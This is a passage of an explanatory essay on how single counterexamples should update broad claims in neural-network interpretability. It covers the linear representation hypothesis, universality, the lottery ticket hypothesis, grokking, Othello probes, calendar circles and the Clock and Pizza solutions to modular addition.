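# How Single Counterexamples Should Update Broad Empirical Claims in Interpretability

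## Broad claims about neural networks and counterexamples from small models

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the network does well on a set of examples, so no programmer writes down the procedure the network follows. Interpretability researchers try to recover that procedure. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) describe the aim of the field's most ambitious branch as reverse engineering the network's computation into a complete account, possibly as explicit as pseudocode.

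Interpretability researchers have few established laws, so they rely on a handful of broad claims about what to expect inside a neural network. They have found cases that conflict with several of these claims as stated, often in a single very small network that performs an artificial task. Each case is only an apparent counterexample until someone has checked that the researchers interpreted the network correctly.

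Some broad claims about neural networks were intentionally bold. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) offered three "speculative" claims about neural networks and compared them with three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims remain part of cell theory, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought it worth stating a strong version of a belief even at the risk of such an error. They also meant their claims partly as advice on how to study networks, and this advice can stay useful after someone finds a counterexample to the claim behind it.

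### Basic vocabulary

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer is made up of neurons, and each neuron produces one number, its activation, for every input. One can picture the activations of a layer with 48 neurons as a point in a 48-dimensional activation space, where each neuron is one axis. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of neurons.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. The standard example is the curve detector in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah and colleagues found a family of neurons that respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels, each neuron to a different orientation. They generated images that excite the neurons most, rotated pictures until one neuron stopped responding and the next started, and rebuilt the detector by setting its weights by hand. They conceded that this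 evidence could not rule out some rare second kind of image that also activates the neurons. Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The word "feature" has no agreed definition. Bereska and Gavves use it for units of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, which is stricter than the definition given here.

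A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable step of its computation. One InceptionV1 circuit detects cars by combining windows in the upper part of its field of view with wheels in the lower part. Olah and colleagues stress that claims about circuits are easy to test, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change.

Two tools, probes and interventions, recur in the disputes. A probe is a small model trained to read a property from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. In an intervention, researchers change the activations to see whether the output changes as predicted. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning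 and colleagues (2024) trained networks to memorise and repeat a sequence of symbols. They then altered the stored activations to swap one symbol for another at a chosen position, and checked whether the network repeated the sequence with the new symbol.

A toy model is a small network trained on a simple, fully understood task so that researchers can study its workings completely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, had a network squeeze five features into two activations and then reconstruct all five:

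h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x holds the strengths of the five features, h holds the two activations, W and b are the learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two, with some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. They had made up the features themselves, so they knew what the true features were, which nobody knows for a large language model. They also warned that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

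### Four broad claims

The linear representation hypothesis (LRH) is the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. If feature i has direction Wᵢ and strength xᵢ, the activations are the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. The usual example uses word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Elhage and colleagues set out the hypothesis under this name in 2022, and Csordás and colleagues trace the underlying idea to Smolensky in 1986. The strong form of the LRH covers all features, and the weak form covers only some.

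Universality is the claim that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Earlier researchers had suggested a similar idea, called "convergent learning", but the best-known version comes from Olah and colleagues. They found curve detectors and one other family of simple visual detectors in four image classifiers of different designs, but called this evidence anecdotal.

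Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis (LTH), that a randomly initialised dense network contains a sparse subnetwork that can match the full network's performance when trained alone. To find such a subnetwork, which they call a winning ticket, they trained the full network, deleted the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their initial values, and trained the resulting subnetwork. On small image tasks, they found winning tickets with 10–20% of the original weights or fewer. The same subnetworks performed worse when they were given new random initial values.

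Grokking is generalisation that appears long after a network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*, after training a small network on half of the table for division modulo 97 (arithmetic that wraps round at 97). The network answered its training questions almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but needed close to a million to do as well on the other half. The broad claims are the many explanations of this observation. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the delay to competition between a circuit that memorises the training data and a slower-learned one that generalises. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours the generalising circuit because that circuit needs smaller weights to give equally confident answers. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking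 as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute the delay to the network first fitting the data with its initial features and learning better ones late.

### Strict claims and existence claims

A strict claim is a claim that something holds in every case of a stated kind. The philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science on an asymmetry in such claims. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it, because the next one may be black. The refutation is deductive, since "every A is B" and "this A is not B" cannot both be true. Popper therefore compared laws of nature to prohibitions. The law of conservation of energy, for example, amounts to the claim that there is no perpetual motion machine, so one such machine would refute it.

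Popper attached two qualifications that matter for small networks. The first concerns what "every" covers. Olah and colleagues write that they found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they had carefully examined, a claim about a finite list that anyone with time can verify by checking each model. "Every vision model has curve detectors" can't be verified this way because it also covers models that nobody has built yet. The second is that refuting a law requires a reproducible effect, not a stray anomaly. Reproducibility is easy to check in a toy model because one can retrain it from a new random start, and Csordás and colleagues report their results as averages over five runs. Popper also admitted that a determined defender can always avoid refutation by changing a definition or adding an assumption, though whether that is legitimate is a separate question.

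By contrast, a single example can prove an existence claim, which says that at least one thing of some kind exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses the example "unicorns exist" and points out that failing to see a unicorn in one place does not show that there are none somewhere else. The weak form of the LRH is an existence claim, so a feature that a network does not store as a direction is no evidence against the claim that it stores some other feature that way.

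Many claims mix the two forms, and the lottery ticket hypothesis (LTH) is the clearest case. In Frankle and Carbin's formal statement, a mask m marks which weights to keep, and the prediction is that some mask keeps far fewer weights while letting the network train at least as fast and reach at least the same accuracy as the full network. If the claim is read as covering every dense network, it has the form "for every network there is a mask", and a single network with no such mask would refute it. But showing that no such mask exists would require ruling out every possible mask, and the smallest network in the paper has about 266,000 weights and so about 2^266,000 masks. In practice, an experimenter can report only that one search method failed to find a suitable mask, which does not logically refute the claim.

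### Generic claims and laws with exceptions

Most of what scientists say about living things allows exceptions but claims more than that some case exists. "Ravens are black" is true although albino ravens exist. Linguists call such sentences generics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* collects examples of their odd truth conditions. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although only mature females do. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only about one tick in a hundred carries it, and reject "books are paperbacks" although most books are. So a generic is neither a loose way of saying "all" nor equivalent to "most".

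For generic claims about neural networks, the narrower sense, that something usually or typically holds, is the useful one because it gives us a frequency to estimate. One counterexample does not contradict such a claim, but it can still be evidence against it. An exception found on the first careful look should worry a defender more than one found after a thousand conforming cases. A polysemantic neuron, such as one that responds to both cats and cars, refutes the claim that every neuron stands for one understandable property. Olah and colleagues, who reported the cat-and-car neuron themselves, had claimed only that neurons, or failing that other directions, are typically understandable.

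Mendel's law of segregation, also from biology, is the standard example of a useful generalisation with exceptions. Under this law, a parent carries two copies of each gene and passes exactly one to each offspring. Sometimes a pair of chromosomes fails to separate and the child receives both, which is the usual cause of Down syndrome. Geneticists know this and rightly still use the law to predict inheritance.

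Philosophers have often treated laws like Mendel's as holding *ceteris paribus*, "other things being equal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) presents the main difficulty as a dilemma, in which the law is false without the qualification but with it risks becoming "all As are Bs, except when they aren't", which no observation could contradict. Naming the conditions avoids this problem where possible. For example, a test could contradict "networks with more than 500 units store each symbol along its own directions", but not "networks do so unless something interferes". For many generalisations, though, no finite list of conditions is enough. Birds can fly, other things being equal, but nobody can list everything that might stop one. *Generic Generalizations in Science* argues instead that an important class of these supposed laws are really generics, and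 that philosophers came to read them as *ceteris paribus* laws by historical accident. On either view, a single exception doesn't refute the generalisation. The generic reading is less misleading because it doesn't suggest that a complete list of conditions exists.

### Causal claims

A causal claim of the form "X is what produces Y" can mean several things. It may mean that X is sufficient for Y, which a case of X without Y would refute. It may mean that X is necessary for Y, which a case of Y without X would refute. Or it may mean only that X produced Y in the examples studied, in which case a new example with a different cause does not contradict it.

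Varma and colleagues argue that three ingredients together are *sufficient* for grokking. Kumar and colleagues then exhibited small networks that grok with no weight decay, while the overall size of their weights grows, and presented these as counterexamples to theories that rely on weight decay. These networks refute the claim that weight decay is necessary for grokking, but not the claim that the three ingredients are sufficient. Yet Varma and colleagues also list several rival explanations of grokking and argue that theirs is of the correct kind, which invites the reader to take it as *the* explanation. Kumar and colleagues are no more consistent. They write in their abstract that grokking "can arise due to" the change in training dynamics, but in their introduction that it "is caused by" delayed feature learning.

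Researchers can hold other things equal more easily when testing causal claims about neural networks than about economies or patients, because they can often retrain the same network on the same data with one setting changed.

### One sentence, two readings

English uses the same grammar for generics, such as "tigers are striped", and for statements about particular tigers, such as "tigers are on the front lawn". Broad claims in interpretability have the same form, so "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks" could mean that some do, that they usually do, or that they always do. Olah and colleagues were aware of this ambiguity. They left open whether the shared features they had found were "the exception or the rule", and described the strongest version of the claim, under which one could draw up a periodic table of visual features.

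Recent results on universality appear contradictory because they bear on different readings of the claim. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* compares how language models represent and compare numbers. Models within the Qwen family had highly consistent circuits, but models from other families did the task in qualitatively different ways. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* reports that a few hundred features shared between two large vision models are enough to recover 89–98% of the classification accuracy of the full circuits in both. The number-comparison result refutes the strict reading of universality. The vision result supports the existence reading, and perhaps the generic reading for vision models. A difference between language models is not evidence against that generic reading, because it covers only vision models.

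The linear representation hypothesis (LRH) has divided readers in the same way. Csordás and colleagues found that their smallest networks store symbols by magnitude instead of direction. They offered this as a counterexample only to the strong form of the LRH, and say there is ample evidence that linear encoding occurs. Elhage and colleagues had hypothesised that linear representation is "widespread", while acknowledging that nonlinear representations can be constructed. If the finding holds up, it refutes the strict version but is only one exception to the version Elhage and colleagues wrote. Readers can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the LRH is true, because they use the name for different claims.

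| Claim | Strict | Generic | Existence | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRH | All features are directions (strong form) | Linear representation is widespread (Elhage and colleagues) | Some features are directions (weak form) | – |
| Universality | The same features form in every model | Shared features are the rule | Some features recur in several models | – |
| LTH | Every dense network contains a winning ticket | Dense networks typically contain one | This network contains one | Training works by finding and training a ticket (a separate, untested conjecture of Frankle and Carbin) |
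| Explanations of grokking | Grokking never occurs without X | – | X can produce grokking | Grokking "is caused by" delayed feature learning (Kumar and colleagues) |

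## Pin down what the linear representation hypothesis claims

Researchers have published at least half a dozen versions of the linear representation hypothesis (LRH), and a result that refutes one version may not refute the others. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) found 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from 2025. Many papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method. Anyone judging a counterexample therefore has to establish which version it tests before asking whether the experiment was sound.

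### The 2022 definition and its strong and weak forms

Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined the hypothesis as the claim that features are directions that add up. The claim's scope depends on the definition of "feature", and they considered three. The first counts any function of the input, which would make an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car" as much a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding model discovered before chemists did. They preferred the third, which counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to it.

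They admitted that this definition is slightly circular, and it also protects the hypothesis from counterexamples. A neuron is one axis of activation space, so it is a direction. A property that even very large networks store in some other way would not be a feature, and so could not count against the LRH. Elhage and colleagues noted more generally that whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features", and that one could redescribe even their own example of a nonlinear representation as linear with "more exotic features".

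According to Lee and colleagues, Lewis Smith found this definition vague and in 2024 split it into a strong form, which covers *all* the features a network uses, and a weak form, which covers only *some* of them.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong claim is "almost certainly false" for language models built on the transformer, the standard design for such models, although directions approximate some features well. But its version of the claim is stronger than Smith's because it requires all features to be "linear, universal, scalable, disentangled directions". A feature could fail this requirement by being entangled with another feature while still being a direction. Each added requirement makes the claim easier to refute, so refuting this version does not necessarily refute Smith's.

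### Three meanings of "linear"

Even when the feature is fixed, "linear" can mean several things. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguished three meanings in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. Veitch said in a talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, that they started the project to find out whether the hypothesis is true, but were soon trying to find out "what it even means".

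- **Subspace.** The difference between "king" and "queen" points the same way as the difference between "man" and "woman", and so on for every such pair.
- **Measurement.** A linear probe can read the concept. For example, a weighted sum of activations predicts whether the next word will be English or French.
- **Intervention.** Adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, changes the concept and nothing else. After the words "He is the", it makes "queen" more likely than "king" without changing the language.

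One of these can hold without the others. If a probe detects information that the network never uses, adding the probe's direction to the activations may have no effect. Park and colleagues proved that a suitable inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles, can unify the three. They chose one that puts two concepts at right angles whenever the concepts can vary independently, as sex and language can. They found linear representations of such concepts in the language model LLaMA-2.

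Lee and colleagues point out two limits of this result. It covers only the last layer of a network, whereas researchers often find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. It also applies only to concepts that come in opposed pairs, which excludes a feature such as "the Golden Gate Bridge". Where the result doesn't apply, a failed steering experiment is evidence against only the intervention version, and a linear probe may still read the concept perfectly.

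### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, challenged a different part of the hypothesis, the assumption that each feature occupies a single direction. To tell a two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional features side by side, they call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift of the axes, it splits into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and breeds of dog might be parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible. However you rotate the axes, knowing a point's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions, so the coordinates are never independent.

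They then searched for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. Because a sparse autoencoder can use only a few directions at a time, it tends to cover a circle with many similar directions, so they treated clusters of similar directions as candidate irreducible features. They scored 1,000 clusters for irreducibility in GPT-2, an early language model. The clusters for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century ranked among the top 30, and each formed a circle in calendar order when plotted. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger model.

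To see whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so its circles cannot help it much with this task.

In the two larger models, they trained a probe that maps activations onto a circle. They moved the activation from one day's position to another's and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the answers almost as much as replacing the entire layer's activations. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, the answer depended on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day.

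Whether this refutes one-dimensionality again depends on the definition of a feature. Engels and colleagues note that one can always write a multi-dimensional feature as a sum of one-dimensional ones, so their hypothesis is a stricter version of the old one. If the circle's horizontal and vertical coordinates count as two separate features, the circle is not a counterexample.

The circles count against the claim that features are one-dimensional only if a feature has to be irreducible. That requirement is reasonable, because without it no pattern could contradict the claim. Any pattern in a 48-dimensional space can be written as a sum of 48 one-dimensional components.

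Engels and colleagues also acknowledge that they found few multi-dimensional features. They do not know whether such features are rare or whether their search missed most of them, so the circles are weak evidence of how common exceptions are.

### Features that add and scale

Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2022 definition, replied in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), written in response to an earlier version of the work on circles. Olah called the 2022 definition confusing because it had run together two claims. One is that features are one-dimensional. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which requires two things:

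- **Composition as addition.** When two features are present together, the network represents them by the sum of their separate representations.
- **Intensity as scaling.** When a feature is present more strongly, its representation is the same vector multiplied by a larger number.

A circle can satisfy both conditions. The vector for "Tuesday" can be added to the vectors of other features, and a stronger "Tuesday" lies further out along the same ray from the centre. On this reading, a multi-dimensional feature is a continuous bundle of rays, each with a fixed meaning, that shrinks to a point as the feature fades. Engels and colleagues observed roughly this shape. The direction of greatest variation in their clusters usually tracked intensity, which appeared as the radius of the circle. They suggest thinking of the whole structure as a cone. They also accept that their circles are linear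 in that they lie within a small flat subspace, and nonlinear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension.

Olah considers mathematical linearity by far the more important of the two claims. Most interpretability work can adapt with little change if multi-dimensional features exist, but if features do not add and scale, it is "back to the drawing board".

### Did the reply clarify the claim or move it?

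Olah arguably only clarified the hypothesis. The 2022 definition already included the sum of feature vectors, and the paper directed readers to an appendix on multi-dimensional features, so its authors evidently did not think such features would refute the hypothesis.

But Olah concedes that the appendix never appeared, and the published definition gave each feature one direction. Engels and colleagues took the hypothesis to have historically made both claims. Olah therefore clarified what the hypothesis had always said about how features add, but weakened what it said about their dimension. The one-dimensional claim, read strictly, met a serious counterexample.

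More importantly, the remaining claim could still fail. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) describe a possible case in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained a small network on the 1,000 most populous US cities to predict the direction from one city to another. The network stored each city's map coordinates along linear directions, accurately enough for a probe to locate cities it had not been trained on. Keeping only those directions lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%.

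The idea that scaling a feature's vector changes the feature's intensity doesn't fit coordinates well, because doubling the vector for a coordinate gives a different place rather than a stronger version of the same one. Prieto and colleagues think such "value-coding" features could conflict with mathematical linearity or be an exception to it. So although a linear probe recovers the coordinates almost perfectly, they may be a bigger problem for Olah's version of the hypothesis than the circles are.

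Prieto and colleagues also question what the circles show. They trained a network to compress lists recording which of 10,000 common words occur in passages of Wikipedia. Every input feature was one-dimensional, because a word is either present or absent. The months still formed a circle in the compressed activations. January occurs with December and February more often than with August, and the network could save capacity by giving similar vectors to words that occur together. So a circle of months need not undermine either of Olah's two claims.

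This explains how a circle could arise without a two-dimensional feature, but it does not explain the results of the interventions. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B changed their answers when Engels and colleagues moved a day around its circle, whereas the compressing network never had to calculate with dates. There is also some evidence of continuity. Olah had suggested that finding "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would favour a single continuous feature over a collection of separate ones. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found that phrases for "very early" on a given day lay towards the previous day, and phrases for "very late" lay towards the next.

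### Black and white, mine and yours

In an earlier dispute, an apparent counterexample disappeared when researchers chose a different feature. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) studied a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip the discs they enclose. The network was trained only on lists of moves, with no description of the board. Li and colleagues found that nonlinear probes could recover the colour of the disc on each square from the network's activations, but linear probes did poorly. Disc colour therefore appeared to be a feature that the network represents nonlinearly.

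In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network but asked whether a disc belonged to the current player or the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe classified correctly at five of the network's eight layers, which are numbered from 0.

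| Probe | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black or white | 62.2 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.4 |
| Nonlinear, black or white | 63.4 | 88.6 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 98.3 |
| Linear, mine or yours | 90.9 | 94.8 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.5 |

Guessing the most likely state of each square at each point in the game scores 61.8%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly identical figures for "mine or yours", from 90.8% to 99.5%.

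The same activations can produce both results. For each disc, let m be +1 if it belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 on odd-numbered moves, when Black is the current player, and −1 on even-numbered moves. A disc is black exactly when m × t = +1. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, and no weighted sum of m and t has the same sign as their product in all four cases. So if the network stores m and t along directions, a linear probe can read m but not the disc's colour, while a nonlinear probe can recover the colour by combining m and t.

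The original measurements were therefore correct, and Nanda and colleagues say their own results do not contradict them. Colour is hard to read linearly from this network, but that counts against the strong LRH only if colour is a feature the network uses.

Nanda and colleagues tested their choice of feature by adding the "mine" or "yours" vector for one square to the activations and comparing the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. But Li and colleagues' more complicated method, which relied on nonlinear probes for colour, reached 0.12. Flipping a disc changes the board in the same way whether discs are described by colour or as "mine" and "yours", so we can't tell from this comparison alone which feature the network uses.

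Other evidence favours "mine or yours". The rules for legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the current player and which to the opponent. Some of the network's attention heads, which gather information from earlier moves, attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. Nanda and colleagues could also erase a disc by adding a vector for an empty square, with an average of only 0.02 errors.

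Without such evidence, researchers could explain away any counterexample by choosing a new feature. Nanda and colleagues illustrate the danger with Newton's law of gravity, which uses the square of the distance between two objects. If a neuron's activation is the square of that distance, one could call it a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. Researchers who can choose the feature after seeing the activations can make many codes linear. The new feature in the Othello case was justified because it simplified the account of the network and led to successful new interventions.

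### One model, location, feature and dataset

Lee and colleagues propose removing this freedom by requiring people to state the feature in advance. They mainly target the weak LRH, which they consider harder to handle despite its name. Its defenders can answer every counterexample with "well, that wasn't one of the *some* features!" Supporting examples do not settle much either, because evidence about one feature does not show how a network represents another, and each new language model has a new activation space to examine.

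Their remedy is to tie each claim to a model M, a location l within it, a feature f and a dataset D. The dataset matters because results can change sharply with it. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of analogies of the "king" and "queen" type on one test, but fewer than 30% on a larger one.

Lee and colleagues also separate two questions that much of the literature runs together. The first concerns *forming* a representation, that is, whether the feature becomes linearly readable from the activations. For this they give a formula. Let h(x) be the activations of model M at location l for input x, and let y(x) be the correct value of the feature. Choose a loss ℓ, which measures how wrong a prediction is, and a tolerance ε. The model represents the feature linearly if there are weights W and a constant b such that

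E[ ℓ( W h(x) + b, y(x) ) ] ≤ ε

where E is the average over inputs x drawn from D. If the loss is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, the left-hand side is just the probe's error rate.

The other question is whether the model *uses* the representation. To test this, one starts with a representation that is linear in the sense of the formula, specifies an intervention on h(x), and checks whether the model's output changes as it should. For example, GPT-2 forms the circles but fails at the calendar questions, so those questions give no evidence that it uses the circles.

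Under the formula, with a tolerance of 5%, the Othello network represents "mine or yours" linearly only from layer 2 onwards, and it does not represent colour linearly at any layer. With a tolerance of 10%, "mine or yours" counts as linearly represented at every layer. The tolerance therefore has to be fixed beforehand, so that researchers can't choose it to get the result they want.

The proposal has a gap, however, because the circles can satisfy the formula even though Lee and colleagues list them among the counterexamples to the strong LRH. Engels and colleagues' probe for the days of the week is a linear map from activations to positions on a circle, so the days satisfy the formula if the probe fits closely enough. They would also satisfy it as a seven-way classification, because a linear classifier can pick out each of seven points spaced evenly around a circle.

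The two verdicts are compatible because the strong form requires a single direction, while the formula requires only that a linear probe succeed. The formula doesn't test one-dimensionality or Olah's conditions on adding and scaling, so anyone who wants to dispute those has to state them separately.

### Can a claim about one case still be broad?

The claim that "this Othello network represents 'mine or yours' linearly at layer 4, over these games" is easy to test and could have turned out false, but it is of little interest to anyone who does not study that network. Lee and colleagues want the LRH to be a hypothesis about one specific feature, whereas people cite the LRH because it is supposed to predict what they will find in networks that nobody has examined. If every claim covers a single combination of model, location, feature and dataset, the LRH is only a template for such claims,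 and a counterexample can refute only the claim about its own combination.

The proposal is better used as a building block for broader claims. To make one, a researcher names a set of combinations and says how many of them should satisfy the formula. Requiring all of them gives a strict claim, requiring at least one gives an existence claim, and requiring at least 90% gives a generic claim with a stated threshold. For instance, the recurrent networks studied by Csordás and colleagues would count against a strict claim only if its set included networks of that kind.

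Lee and colleagues describe work by Merullo and colleagues that shows such a claim can be both broad and testable. Merullo and colleagues studied how language models represent facts that link a subject to an object, such as a country to its capital. They found that a linear map from subject to object tends to appear when the items often occur together in the training data, and does not appear when they rarely do, as with companies and their chief executives. This pattern can be used to predict which untested facts will have a linear map and which won't. A common pairing without a linear map would count against the claim.

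Generic claims are also hard to test because estimating how often features are linear requires a fair sample of a network's features, and nobody has a complete list to draw from. There is still no agreed total against which to judge Elhage and colleagues' word "widespread". Lee and colleagues' table contains a dozen studies that found linear representations and about half as many that reported other kinds. These counts don't show how common linear features are, because researchers choose features that they expect to be interesting, and often ones that they expect to be linear.

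### A family of hypotheses

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis must specify the model, the feature, and which changes to a representation change only how it is described. The set of these changes, together with how each acts on the representation, is what mathematicians call a group action.

This is needed because different weights can compute the same function. Elhage and colleagues noted that one can apply an invertible linear transformation to a network's word vectors and undo it in the weights that follow. The model then behaves identically, but its word vectors are different. A claim about the model's behaviour should still hold after such a change; otherwise it describes only one particular set of weights.

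Yao and colleagues distinguish four versions of the LRH. In each, the feature is a different mathematical object and responds differently when the activations change from h to Ah. (Their "subspace" version concerns the line or plane that contains a feature, and should not be confused with Park and colleagues' version of that name, which concerns differences between paired words.)

| Version | What the feature is | Effect of changing h to Ah | What would count against it |
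|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | A constant difference v between activations | v becomes Av | Pairs whose differences point in different directions |
| Decoding | The weights w of a linear probe | w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw | A property that only a nonlinear probe can read |
| Superposition | A direction Wᵢ with a strength xᵢ, added to others | Wᵢ becomes AWᵢ, and xᵢ stays the same | Features whose joint representation is not a sum |
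| Subspace | A line, plane or larger flat space | It becomes another of the same dimension | A feature that fits in no space of the stated dimension |

A displacement, such as a steering vector, is easy to confuse with a probe because a computer stores both as lists of numbers of the same length. If both are (1, 1) in a two-dimensional activation space, they point in the same direction, and the cosine of the angle between them is 1. Stretching the first axis by a factor of ten changes the displacement to (10, 1), but the probe has to become (0.1, 1) to give the same readings. The cosine then falls to about 0.2. Whether a probe and a steering vector point the same way therefore depends on the choice of axes as well as on the network.

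On this account, the circles for days and months are compatible with linearity. The feature is a plane instead of a line, and an invertible linear transformation maps planes to planes and lines to lines. The Othello network's discs, described by colour, are evidence against the decoding version of the hypothesis for that feature, but they aren't direct evidence about displacements. Yao and colleagues hold that two claims are directly comparable only if they concern the same kind of object and allow the same changes of description. Otherwise both may be correct without supporting each other, and by the same reasoning, one may be false without weakening the other.

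Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, and that the angles in those weights are facts about the network people actually have. But they reply that anyone drawing a more general conclusion from these angles must first show that the angles stay the same when the network is retrained from different starting points.

They also concede that a claim can meet their requirement trivially if so few changes of description are allowed that almost any claim would stay true. They therefore measure a claim's strength by the largest set of changes that leaves it true. Lee and colleagues' formula does well by this standard. If a linear probe with weights W can read a feature from h, a probe with weights WA⁻¹ can read it equally well from Ah, so the feature stays linearly readable under any invertible linear change of the activations.

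## Check whether two solutions to modular addition really differ

Refuting the strict version of universality requires two networks that learned the same task in different ways. In 2023, researchers seemed to have found such a pair trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Two years later, another group examined the same saved networks and concluded that both work the same way. Most of the measurements from both groups are still valid, and the groups mainly disagree about how much two solutions must share to count as the same.

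### Addition around a circle

Modular addition gives the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. On a 12-hour clock, p is 12 and 8 + 6 = 2. The networks in this dispute used p = 59, which gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 sums. Each number from 0 to 58 enters the network as an embedding, a learned list of values for that number. The network then gives each of the 59 possible answers a score, called a logit, and outputs the answer with the highest score.

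The network receives the numbers only as arbitrary labels, so nothing tells it that 4 comes after 3. Even so, the embeddings often arrange themselves in a circle. In a suitable plane, the embedding of a lies close to the point

E_a = (cos(wa), sin(wa)), with w = 2πk/p

The whole number k is the circle's frequency. With k = 1, the numbers run around the circle in order, as on a clock. With k = 17, each step from one number to the next moves 17/59 of the way around the circle. A trained network usually has several circles with different frequencies, each in its own plane.

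### The Clock and the Pizza

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, a separate study from the Othello one, worked out how small transformers use these circles. They concluded that the networks turn addition into rotation. The network multiplies coordinates of the two embeddings and combines the products, following two identities from school trigonometry:

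cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a+b))

sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) = sin(w(a+b))

The result is the point on the circle that belongs to the sum. To score a candidate answer c, the network multiplies this point's coordinates by those of c and adds the products:

Clock score = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c))

The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other.

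This method, later named the Clock, requires the network to multiply one input by another. An ordinary layer can't easily do that, because it only adds up weighted inputs and applies a ReLU. Attention can, because it calculates the weight it gives each embedding from the inputs themselves.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked what a network does without this ability. They described a second method, the Pizza, which starts by averaging the two embeddings:

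(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose angle is half that of the sum. All pairs with the same sum share this line, but their midpoints can fall on either side of the centre, so the network has to treat the two sides alike. Absolute values do this, and a layer can build them from ReLUs, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If the midpoint (x, y) is at distance r from the centre and at angle t, then

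|x| − |y| = r(|cos t| − |sin t|) ≈ r cos(2t)

Doubling the half-angle recovers the full angle w(a+b). The same trick with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the sine. The network then scores c as before:

Pizza score = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The approximation is rough. At 22.5 degrees, it gives 0.54 instead of 0.71. Trained networks do better by using more terms. One network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed used 44 neurons for a single circle, and the neurons' combined output closely followed a cosine.

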